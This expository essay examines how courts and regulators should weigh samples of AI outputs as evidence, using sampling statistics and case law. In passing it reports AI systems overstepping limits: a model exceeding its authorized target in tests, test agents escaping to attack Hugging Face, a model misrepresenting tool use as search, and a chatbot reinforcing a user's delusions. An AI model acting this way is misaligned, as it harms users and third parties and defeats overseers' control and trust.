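# Sampling standards for evidence of AI misbehavior in courts and before regulators

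## What can an example of AI misbehavior prove?

Generative AI models, such as those behind the chatbot ChatGPT, produce text, images or actions in response to a request. When someone alleges before a court or regulator that a model behaved dangerously or unlawfully, the evidence usually includes examples of its output. A conversation in the file may come from a user's own phone or from an expert who spent a week trying to make the model misbehave. The two can look the same on paper but support different conclusions, and a judge cannot tell from the text alone which conclusion it supports.

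### Why outputs vary

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the model takes the most likely fragment, and at higher values it picks less likely fragments more often. Another setting, the random seed, fixes the sequence of draws, so the same request can produce a different answer with a different seed.

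*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Larsen put 876 requests to four small open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five seeds, and had another AI model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew different labels in different runs. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers. A plaintiff could submit a genuine full answer to that request as evidence, and the developer could submit a genuine refusal.

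Most of the copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Errors by the labeling model also caused some of the measured variation. Larsen's percentages come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and may not apply to them, though random drawing is common to most language models. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's overall score barely changed over ten repetitions of a test, yet models with almost identical scores differed widely in how consistently they answered any given question. A model can therefore have a steady overall rate and still answer a particular user's question unpredictably.

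Besides chance, the result depends on the wording of the prompt and everything earlier in the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and may weaken as a conversation grows, so a model that points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent may not keep doing so after many messages. The model's version and the protections around it can also change the result completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without those safeguards, the 48% does not measure how often it did this when customers used it. The 0% does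 not prove much beyond the test either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the same model, cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A genuine output proves that one version of a model can behave in a particular way under particular conditions. To learn how often it does, a court or regulator also needs to know how many times the model was run under those conditions.

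### The vocabulary of counting

The *population* is all the cases a claim is about, such as every conversation with a model in a given month. The *sampling unit* is the thing being counted, which may be a response, a prompt with its output, a conversation, a user or, for a model that carries out work on a computer, a task. *Prevalence* is the share of the population in which the behavior occurs. The *denominator* is the number of cases examined or attempts made, out of which the bad outcomes are counted.

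Investigators who cannot examine a whole population draw a sample from a list or store, the *sampling frame*, which may omit part of the population. In *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, Kaye and Stern (2025) give the example of a telephone poll that leaves out cell phones. If cell phone users hold different views, the poll is unlikely to capture them, however many people the pollsters call. Logs of AI conversations have the same problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. Their frame left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.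 They note that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. A claim about a business customer's use would concern conversations outside this frame.

In a *random sample*, every unit has a known chance of selection, so an investigator can project the result to the population (strictly, to the frame). In a *targeted search*, the investigator picks cases because they are likely to show the behavior, so cannot project the result as a rate. Kaye and Stern list lawyers choosing cases for trial as one situation where selection bias is acute. They also warn that "representative sample" is "not a well-defined technical term", so a party that uses the phrase still has to explain how it chose its cases.

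An *in-use output* is one the model produced for an ordinary user. A *demonstration* is one that a party, its lawyers or a tester obtained to show what the model can do. The *worst case* is the most harmful behavior that anyone can obtain under stated conditions and with stated effort. The term has no fixed meaning unless both are stated, because a tester with more time or better access may obtain something worse.

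### Four claims that one exhibit can seem to support

A party that shows a bad output may be making any of these claims:

1. The behavior happened at least once.
2. Someone can obtain it with a stated effort.
3. It happens at a stated rate on a given kind of prompt.
4. It happens at a stated rate in ordinary use.

One authentic output is enough to prove that the behavior happened. To show that a tester can obtain it with a stated amount of effort, a party also needs a record of what the tester did, including how many tries it took. To show how often it happens on a kind of prompt, the party must describe that kind, give a rule for choosing prompts within it, and count both good and bad responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) distinguishes measuring such a rate from red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for inputs that produce severe failures.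 Its own method estimates how probable a behavior is under a specified distribution of prompts. Showing how often the behavior happens in ordinary use requires either a full count of real traffic or a random sample of it.

All four claims can be true of one model at once, with numbers that look nothing alike. Suppose that a chatbot holds 10 million conversations in a month and that 600 of them contain unlawful advice. A lawyer for injured users exhibits 20 of the 600. A tester writes 200 prompts on subjects where the model seems likely to go wrong and gets unlawful advice on 40. A determined adversary makes five sustained efforts to extract such advice, and one succeeds. (The figures are invented. In a real dispute nobody would know the 600 without reviewing every conversation, and the parties would have to argue over an estimate.)

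| Evidence | Count | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's exhibits | 20 conversations, no denominator | It happened at least 20 times |
| Adversary's efforts | 1 success in 5 | Someone can obtain it with effort of that kind |
| Tester's prompts | 40 of 200 (20%) | The rate on those prompts |
| The month's conversations | 600 of 10 million (0.006%) | The rate in ordinary use |

All 20 exhibits contain unlawful advice because somebody searched for conversations that did. If the lawyer had drawn 20 conversations at random, the chance of finding even one with unlawful advice would have been about 0.12%, or one in 830. A juror who spends an afternoon reading only the exhibits could easily conclude, wrongly, that the chatbot often gives such advice. A juror could just as easily take the 20 for the full extent of the problem and miss the 580 other conversations with unlawful advice.

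The tester's 20% is more misleading if someone reads it as the rate in ordinary use. Applied to the month's traffic, it would imply 2 million conversations with unlawful advice, more than 3,000 times the true number. But the developer's 0.006% doesn't refute the tester's figure, because both could be correct. Suppose, say, that 3,000 of the month's conversations raised questions like the tester's, and the model gave unlawful advice in a fifth of those and in no others. Only users who asked such questions would then be at risk, and their risk would be one in five. The tester's figure is therefore more useful for deciding whether the chatbot is fit to answer those questions.

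The adversary also succeeded a fifth of the time, but the two rates are not comparable. The tester's rate is per prompt, while the adversary's is per campaign. Each campaign might run to hundreds of prompts over several days, and success becomes more likely with every further try. We therefore cannot infer the response to a single prompt from one success in five campaigns. The low rate in ordinary use also doesn't limit how severe the harm could be, since the adversary may have extracted something worse than anything among the 600. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that its own sampling method would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations if it sampled only one million, so adversarial testing remains necessary.

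A developer could truthfully tell a regulator that 99.994% of conversations contained no unlawful advice, but the other 0.006% amounts to 600 conversations, or about 20 a day. Kaye and Stern observe that actual numbers may be more informative than percentages when the base is very large or very small, and they suggest asking for the numbers behind any percentage. Here the regulator needs the count to see the scale of the harm, and the percentage to compare the result with another model or with a month in which traffic was different.

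### Chosen prompts and ordinary use in practice

OpenAI has published some evidence on how far the tester's figure differs from the ordinary rate in practice. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common after the release of a new model. One used prompts that had previously provoked misbehavior. The other took a random sample of recent conversations, removed the last response from each and had the new model write a replacement. The comparison covered categories where both methods applied and the real frequency of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, while the provoking prompts did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

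However, the random sample could not replace a count of real use. The researchers predicted that one behavior, in which the model used a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000, but the later figure was 35.2. OpenAI also measured its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because the logs are private.

A similar gap appears in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). On a set of difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader scored one version of GPT-5 as 27% compliant with the company's standards and its successor as 92% compliant. The failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. For challenging mental health conversations in recent real traffic, OpenAI estimated a drop of 65%. The company had picked the test cases because they were likely to produce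 bad responses, and it states that the error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It would therefore be misleading for a plaintiff to cite the 73% as the failure rate in ordinary conversations, or for a developer to cite the 89% as the improvement that users saw.

### How the unit changes the rate

Even when both sides accept the same facts about ordinary use, they can report different rates by counting different things. Suppose the invented chatbot's 10 million conversations contain 50 million responses and involve 2 million users. Each of the 600 bad conversations contains one unlawful response, and 480 different users received those responses. The rate is then 0.0012% of responses, 0.006% of conversations or 0.024% of users. All three rates are correct, although the last is 20 times the first.

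Counting users can give a lower rate than counting conversations. If the same 600 conversations all came from 30 people who kept returning to one subject, the rate per user would be 0.0015%, a quarter of the rate per conversation. The choice of unit can therefore hide whether the conversations were concentrated among a few users or spread across many.

OpenAI's estimates of distress across ChatGPT's users show how much a rate can depend on whether it counts users or messages, though they measure signs in what users wrote, not misbehavior by the model. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* used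 the company's own totals to convert the psychosis and mania rates into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week. OpenAI's estimates for suicide risk are harder to compare because the 0.15% of users covers conversations with explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit indicators. The ratio between those two figures therefore does not isolate the effect of counting users instead of messages.

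Failures can reasonably be counted per response, per person or per conversation. A developer can argue for counting responses because they are what its model produces, and because a rate per response allows a fair comparison between versions whose users have chats of different lengths. A plaintiff can answer that it is people who are harmed, and that someone who sends a hundred messages and receives dangerous advice once has still received it. Counting conversations is a sensible compromise when harm builds up over many exchanges, but only if somebody reads each conversation in full. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations but graded only the final response in each, so their result is a rate per response and would not include earlier failures.

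## Which legal questions depend on how often a model misbehaves?

A court should start from the legal rule it is applying when it chooses a unit or decides whether it needs a rate. Many rules do not involve a rate. Some depend on a count of people or violations, and others on how likely a harm seemed before it happened. The same exhibit can therefore settle one claim in a lawsuit but be of little use for another.

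### When one event is enough

Section 501 of the US Copyright Act makes anyone who violates an owner's exclusive rights an infringer, with no minimum number of copies. One output that reproduces a protected song can prove infringement if the claimant also shows who is legally responsible for the copy. In 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by the German music rights society GEMA over the lyrics of nine songs. Under the US Act, more outputs may not raise the award much. An owner who chooses statutory damages under section 504 receives one award per work, normally between $750 and $30,000. A thousand copies of one lyric still involve one work, although the court might choose a higher figure within the range.

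A claim for injury to a named person also rests on what happened to that person. The *Complaint* (2026) in a stalking case, filed in San Francisco in April, alleges that OpenAI's model GPT-4o told a user he was a "level 10 in sanity" and reinforced his delusions when he should have been getting help. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the suit also alleges that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous. Good responses to 99.99% of other distressed users would not change what ChatGPT told this one, though the wider record could bear on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

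Some laws prohibit a practice outright. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping face images from the internet or security cameras. A regulator that proves a company used such a system does not need to show how often. However, the article applies to selling or using a system for a listed practice, so one strange output from a general chatbot would rarely prove a breach. Probability can still matter when a ban depends on harm. Manipulative techniques, for example, are banned only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

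### Counting violations, losses and the reach of an order

Once a court has found a violation, the amount the defendant pays can depend on the number of violations. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation.

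If California's ceiling applied to the invented chatbot's 600 unlawful conversations with 480 users, a court could impose at most $1.5 million by counting conversations or $1.2 million by counting users. If the same 600 conversations involved only 30 people, the maximum from counting users would fall to $75,000. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about encyclopedia salespeople, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false statements rather than each false statement. It is unclear whether judges will treat chatbot users the same way. The lawyer's 20 exhibits alone would support at most $50,000, so a state that wants more has to count the other violations or estimate them from a sample.

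Section 17206 of the California law also directs the court to consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, so two defendants with the same number of violations can pay different penalties.

Damages for a large group depend on how many people suffered a loss and how much each lost. To sue as a class for damages in a US federal court, people usually have to show first, under Rule 23, that their common questions outweigh their individual ones. This depends on how widely they share the problem, which a low overall failure rate does not reveal. Twenty bad conversations could each have a different cause, but a missing safeguard may be common to every user even if it harmed very few of them.

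An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can follow from a single violation. The California law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business "act or practice", so one act is enough. The scope of the order is a separate question. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published an administrative judge's refusal to impose an order covering all of the manufacturer's farm equipment. The hazard was peculiar to certain gasoline tractors that the company no longer made, and the company had by then given an adequate warning. A plaintiff who has proved that one version of a model fails on one subject would face a similar objection to an order covering every version and subject. To overcome it, the plaintiff would need evidence from the other versions and subjects.

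### Other incidents as evidence

A plaintiff suing over a single injury will often want to show the jury what happened to other users. US courts in product-liability cases generally admit other incidents only if they occurred in circumstances substantially similar to the plaintiff's. This test builds on Federal Rule of Evidence 401, which requires evidence to make a relevant fact more or less probable, and Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value. Each additional incident can prolong the trial, because the parties may dispute what happened.

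How similar the incidents must be depends on what they are meant to prove. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a case about a helicopter engine, a federal appeals court explained that less similarity is required when a plaintiff uses other incidents to show notice, meaning that the manufacturer knew or should have known of a possible danger. The earlier incident then only has to be similar enough to have served as a warning. A plaintiff needs a closer match to show that the product was defective. If the incidents are meant to prove what caused the injury, their conditions must match closely enough to make other explanations unlikely.

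The administrative judge in *International Harvester* discussed two Michigan cases about notice. In one, the defendant had heard of about 40 similar blowouts during the repair of truck tires, and the court held that it might therefore have had a duty to warn even expert repairers. The court didn't need to know what fraction of tire repairs ended in a blowout, because those reports were enough to raise the question of a warning. The other case involved a one-of-a-kind asphalt-laying machine with no earlier accidents to alert anyone.

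For an AI model, the relevant circumstances would probably include the version, the safeguards around it, and the subject and length of the conversation. A complaint about last year's model could have put the developer on notice of a problem that later injured someone. But to use the same complaint as proof of a defect in this year's model, the plaintiff should have to show that the fault survived the update. An incident after the injury cannot prove what the developer knew beforehand, although it may still help to show a defect.

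Incidents can satisfy the similarity rule without being typical. A plaintiff could satisfy it with 40 dangerous answers to nearly identical prompts while leaving out 4,000 safe answers to the same prompts. The 40 answers might prove notice, but they would not show how often the model gives dangerous answers.

Defendants often cite an absence of accidents. In *Jones v. Pak-Mor Manufacturing* (1985), the Arizona Supreme Court allowed such evidence if the manufacturer first laid a foundation, including proof that it would probably have learned of any accidents that occurred. An AI developer that says it has received no complaints should likewise have to show how much comparable use there was and how complaints would have reached it.

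### Deception and unfairness at the FTC

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Under the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled. It is enough that a practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. Because this is a share of consumers, it can be measured with a survey but not by sampling the model's outputs.

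Outputs become relevant when an advertising claim concerns how well the product works, and the claim's wording determines what must be measured. If a developer advertises that its chatbot never gives instructions for self-harm, one genuine output containing such instructions disproves the claim. Testing a claim that the chatbot rarely gives them requires a rate, and testing a claim that a new safeguard has halved failures requires two rates, measured on comparable traffic. The FTC also regards an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for it. A developer that advertises a low failure rate without having measured it could therefore lose even if the real rate is low.

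The FTC has demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims. It used those words about Firestone, the tire maker, and a federal appeals court later upheld the agency in a case over the company's "Safe Tire" advertisement, *Firestone Tire Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (Edwards, 1973). The FTC has also challenged advertisements that promised a specific weight loss without disclosing that losses of that size were extremely rare. A developer that published a few well-chosen refusals to show that its safeguard works would be open to the same criticism as a plaintiff who exhibits only failures.

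Unfairness is a separate test. The FTC's 1980 policy statement requires that the injury be substantial, that benefits to consumers or competition not outweigh it, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. Congress wrote these principles into the statute in 1994, according to an FTC speech on unfairness. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Trivial or speculative harm does not qualify, and emotional impact ordinarily doesn't either, which could be an obstacle for claims about upsetting chatbot conversations.

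In *International Harvester*, the FTC applied both tests to a rare accident. Hot fuel could shoot out of the company's gasoline tractors if the operator loosened the cap, and the company knew this for 17 years before it warned customers directly. Out of about 1.3 million tractors, the FTC knew of 12 involved in such accidents that injured someone, one of them fatally. That is about one tractor in 108,000 over more than 40 years. The agency held that because the risk was so small, the tractors were reasonably fit for use and the company's silence was not deceptive.

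The commission found the same failure to warn unfair. The burns were severe, and farmers could not reasonably avoid a danger they did not know about. The company's eventual warning program cost about $2.8 million, including a mailing to some 630,000 customers. The commissioners did not consider that large relative to the injuries an earlier warning could have prevented. They read the unfairness policy as covering very severe harm to a small number of people.

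A dissenter objected that relying on accident rates amounted to requiring proof of actual injury. The majority replied that, after 40 years and hundreds of thousands of tractors, the accident rate was the best available measure of risk. Without such experience, it would turn to the most probative indirect evidence. A new AI model has no comparable history, so I expect the indirect evidence to include adversarial tests and reports about earlier versions. Even the tractor figure was a minimum, since the record held more than 90 cases of spurting fuel, most without significant burns, and the FTC thought others had probably gone unrecorded.

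### Probability and severity in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act has no formula for weighing a rare, severe harm against a frequent, minor one, and the relative weight of probability and severity varies from duty to duty.

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. A regulator does not need a misbehavior rate to place a model in this class, because classification under Article 51 depends mainly on capabilities. These are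 presumed to be high enough if training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to test the model, including adversarially, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These duties cover foreseeable harm, so the provider must act before any harm occurs. On my reading, which risks need attention depends mainly on their severity and reach, and probability matters more when the provider decides how much protection is adequate.

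A *serious incident*, by contrast, is defined by its outcome. The qualifying outcomes include a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights. One is enough if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. A provider with a reporting duty could not justify leaving out a death by pointing to ten million other conversations that its model had handled safely, but it could dispute whether the model contributed. A regulator's file of incident reports would not include how much the model was used, though, so an increase from 10 reports to 20 might only reflect a doubling of use.

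### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the public internet and carried out the attack, which no random sample of ChatGPT conversations would have contained. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the incident involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The evaluation group METR investigated the attack separately.

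The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, with safeguards deliberately left out or removed. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. To prove this, the state needs evidence of what OpenAI knew and what it could have done, but not of what share of all test runs ended in an escape.

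The complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Under section 3480 of California's Civil Code, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, so the state must show how widely the danger extended, even if there was only one attack. For the part of the case about deception, the court would compare OpenAI's promises about monitoring and secure testing with what it actually did.

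Bonta also argues that the attack was not isolated. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the complaint also alleges it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. We can't calculate a failure rate from this count without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be one in ten if it ran 800 tests, but one in 100,000 if it ran 8 million. For foreseeability, I think the dates matter more than the rate. Similar incidents could have warned OpenAI only if it knew about them before July, though those it discovered later may support an order against a continuing danger.

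The choice of unit would also greatly affect the penalties. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 for each of the two named defendants. If it instead counted each customer who received a misleading safety promise, the maximum could be far higher.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards. If the whole industry has the problem and nobody has solved it, the attack may not show that OpenAI was unusually careless. But a danger that every lab had recognized is easier to foresee, so this defense could also help the state.

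The two sides also disagree about who is responsible for the missing numbers. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of the "full universe of incidents", while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state has a good argument that a company should not benefit from a missing rate that only it could calculate. Bonta was repeating the accusations in a newsletter when The News International published *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* on November 23, 2026, and there was no report of a ruling on them.

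### Would a demand for rates excuse rare catastrophes?

If courts always required proof of prevalence, OpenAI could defend itself over the Hugging Face attack by pointing to all the tests in which nothing happened. The worst harms often have an observed rate of zero until the first disaster, so requiring proof of prevalence in every case would protect developers most when the potential harm to the public is greatest.

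The answer is to demand prevalence only where the legal element depends on it. Negligence law already has a way of handling rare harms. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion loss and a thousand certain losses of $10 each have the same expected loss, $10,000. Under this formula they justify the same spending on prevention, although a random sample would easily find the small losses and almost certainly miss the large one.

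I think this reply succeeds, but probability still matters to the case. Developers can fairly argue that a persistent tester may get something alarming out of almost any model. If one severe output always proved an unreasonable risk, no precaution would ever be enough. A plaintiff claiming unreasonable risk should therefore offer some evidence of how likely the harm was, even if only a rough estimate from tests and earlier warnings. When the harm has already happened, the court knows it was possible but still has to judge the risk as it looked beforehand, even though warnings tend to seem clearer after a disaster.

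Plaintiffs can misuse the reply as well, by proving one grave event and then asking for penalties or an order as though such events were common. Each remedy should have to meet its own evidential requirement:

| Legal question | Quantity needed | Suitable sample or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model copy this work or injure this person? | One event and its cause | The authentic output and its full context; no sample needed |
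| Did the developer have notice? | Earlier warnings | Dated reports of broadly similar incidents |
| Was the model defective, and did the defect cause the harm? | Failures under matching conditions | Closely similar incidents; repeated tests of the same version |
| How large are the penalties or group damages? | Number of violations or people harmed; loss per person | Full count, or a random sample projected to the population |
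| How far should an order reach? | Versions, subjects and users affected | Separate samples from each |
| Does a safeguard work as advertised? | One failure if the claim is "never"; otherwise a rate | Random sample of the use the claim covers |
| Does a claim mislead consumers? | Share of reasonable consumers misled | Survey of the intended audience |
| Is an injury substantial under the FTC's unfairness test? | Number harmed and severity, or risk of grave harm | Random sample for common harms; incident records and targeted search for rare ones |
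| Is there a systemic risk under the EU AI Act? | Capabilities, reach, probability and severity | Adversarial tests and data on use |
| Was there a serious incident under the EU AI Act? | One listed outcome linked to the system | Incident record; no sample needed |

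## When do courts accept a sample as proof about the whole?

A court cannot review ten million conversations one by one, so a party that has to prove how many violations occurred, or how much a large group lost, will usually offer a sample. American judges have argued for decades about when a sample can represent the rest, mostly in disputes over unpaid wages, discrimination and pollution. They have no general rule. Justice Kennedy, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), declined to set one and held that the answer depends on the purpose of the sample and on what the particular claim requires.

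### When the defendant kept no records

Tyson paid workers at its pork plant in Iowa for only part of the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, and it never recorded how long anyone took. Federal law requires overtime pay only after 40 hours a week, so each worker had to prove their total weekly hours. The workers' expert analyzed 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 minutes in a third.

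A second expert added the average to each worker's recorded hours. For a worker in the third department with 39.125 recorded hours in a six-day week, this meant adding 2.125 hours and subtracting one hour that Tyson had already paid for. The total was 40.25 hours, so Tyson owed that worker a quarter of an hour of overtime. By this method, 212 of the 3,344 class members never reached 40 hours and could recover nothing.

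The figure of 744 is the number of observations, but LexBlog's *FLSA and Mt. Clemens After Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) mistakenly gives it as the number of employees. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, counted about 53 employees for each activity the expert timed.

Kennedy upheld the verdict because each worker could have relied on the same study in an individual suit. The workers were all in one plant, did similar work and came under one pay policy, and Tyson had not kept records that would have provided better evidence. The reasoning goes back to *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), in which seven workers and their union sued on behalf of about 300 others over unpaid time spent walking to their workstations. The employer had broken its legal duty to keep records, and the Supreme Court would not let it benefit from their absence. Workers in that position need only prove their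 hours by a reasonable inference. The employer must then produce exact figures or show why the inference is unreasonable.

Thomas objected that the study showed how much the workers differed. In two of the departments, putting on gear at the lockers before a shift took one worker 0.583 minutes and another more than 10. If the averages were even slightly too high, another 282 people had no claim. The jury apparently thought they were too high, since it awarded $2.9 million instead of the roughly $6.7 million the experts had calculated. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that nobody could tell from the lump sum which workers the jury considered underpaid. So a sample may be good enough to prove a total without showing whom the defendant owes.

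If a developer has deleted a user's chatbot conversations, the user could try the *Mt. Clemens* argument. The user would first have to find a legal duty to keep the conversations, and privacy law may encourage developers to delete them.

### Anecdotes and "Trial by Formula"

Five years before the Tyson case, in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. They alleged that a company-wide culture let bias affect the decisions of thousands of managers. The only common policy the Court found was to leave those decisions to local managers.

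Under the women's proposed trial plan, a court-appointed official would depose a sample of them to work out what share had valid claims and how much back pay they had lost on average. The court would then apply those results to everyone else. The justices rejected this as "Trial by Formula." As Proskauer's *Supreme Court Tightens Class Action Rules* explains, Wal-Mart was entitled to further proceedings about what each woman should receive. Kennedy later used the individual-suit test to reconcile the two cases, reasoning that a woman suing alone could not have proved her claim with depositions about how other managers had treated other women.

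The Court also gave little weight to the women's 120 accounts, about one for every 12,500 class members according to Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes*. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a race discrimination case that the government won, there were about 40 accounts for a class of some 334 people, or roughly one for every eight.

The precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many cases it contains and hardly at all on what fraction of a large population they make up, so it would be a mistake to turn this comparison into a rule about sample size. A random sample of 120 women would have given the Court good evidence about all 1.5 million. But nobody drew these women at random. Accounts that lawyers collect can prove only a minimum rate, which does depend on the fraction of the population they cover. If every account was true, at least 12% of the *Teamsters* class had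 suffered discrimination, compared with at least 0.008% of the Wal-Mart class. By the same arithmetic, the lawyer's 20 exhibits from the invented chatbot prove that at least one conversation in 500,000 contained unlawful advice. The government in *Teamsters* also had strong company-wide statistics, and its accounts came from across the company.

The plaintiffs suing Wal-Mart also had statistics, but the Court found that an overall gap between men and women did not show a common cause, since a limited number of stores could have produced it. An overall failure rate for an AI model has the same weakness if business customers have each given the model their own instructions, because one badly configured service could account for most of the failures.

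### Hand-picked cases and small samples

Judges sometimes hold *bellwether* trials, in which they try a few cases out of thousands to learn what the rest are worth. In one case, about 3,000 people in a Houston neighborhood claimed that Chevron had contaminated their land with an old oil storage pit. The trial judge ordered a trial of 30 of them, 15 chosen by each side, and apparently meant the verdict on Chevron's general liability to apply to everyone else.

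*In re Chevron* (1997), a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, blocked a plan to draw conclusions about a large group of cases from a trial of a few. Judge Parker described the plan as a trial of the 15 best and 15 worst cases, and held that only a "randomly selected, statistically significant sample" could support conclusions about the others. Statisticians use "significant" to describe results, not samples, but elsewhere the opinion asks for enough cases to give a stated level of confidence, which is easier to apply. The judge making the projection must also identify the variables that could change the outcome, such as how near people lived to the pit and for how long. Chevron's expert had proposed a stratified selection, which divides a population into groups that differ in such respects and samples each one. For an AI model, the groups might be versions,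 languages or subjects.

A court can't estimate a failure rate from conversations that the two sides picked, even if each side picked the same number and the selection looks fair. Suppose that in a case about the invented chatbot, the plaintiff picked 15 failures and the developer picked 15 good answers. Half of the conversations in the file would be failures, whether the true failure rate was 0.006% or 20%.

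The appeals court let the trial judge hold the 30 trials over Chevron's objection, but barred using their results for or against people whose cases had not been tried. A court could likewise admit hand-picked AI conversations as proof of what they contain, but refuse any inference about the rest of the conversations.

A random sample is not enough if it is tiny or drawn incorrectly. In *Duran v. U.S. Bank* (2014), a California trial judge heard testimony from 21 of 260 loan officers who said the bank owed them overtime. The bank owed none to officers who spent more than half their working time selling outside the office. From this testimony, the judge found that the bank had misclassified all 260. Fisher Phillips' *Duran v. U.S. Bank* reports an estimate of 11.87 hours of unpaid overtime a week, with a *relative margin of error* (the uncertainty as a fraction of the estimate) of 43.3%. The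 true average could have been anywhere from about 6.7 to 17 hours, and the bank would owe two and a half times as much at the top of that range as at the bottom.

The California Supreme Court threw out the judgment. According to Gibson Dunn (2014), a law firm that often defends companies in class actions, the court found that the trial judge had chosen the sample without advice from either side's statisticians and had included the two plaintiffs who brought the suit, and that selection and nonresponse had biased the sample. The misclassification finding had a 13% margin of error, so the bank could have owed nothing to about 34 of the officers.

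The trial judge had also refused to hear anyone outside the sample, including 79 officers who, Fisher Phillips says, had testified that they spent most of their time on outside sales. One truthful exception would have been enough to rebut a finding about all 260 officers, even though the 79 were not a random sample and the bank could not have used them to estimate a rate. If all 79 were right, a random sample of 21 officers would have included none of them only about once in 3,000 draws. Either many of the 79 were wrong or the sample was badly skewed, and the judge had excluded the evidence that would have exposed the problem. A developer facing a projected failure rate should likewise be allowed to present evidence from outside the sample.

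The officers tried again after the reversal and lost. In a footnote to *Duran v. U.S. Bank Nat. Assn* (2018), the California Court of Appeal said it had searched the record for the officers' margin-of-error calculations and found none.

### Can a good sample replace individual proof?

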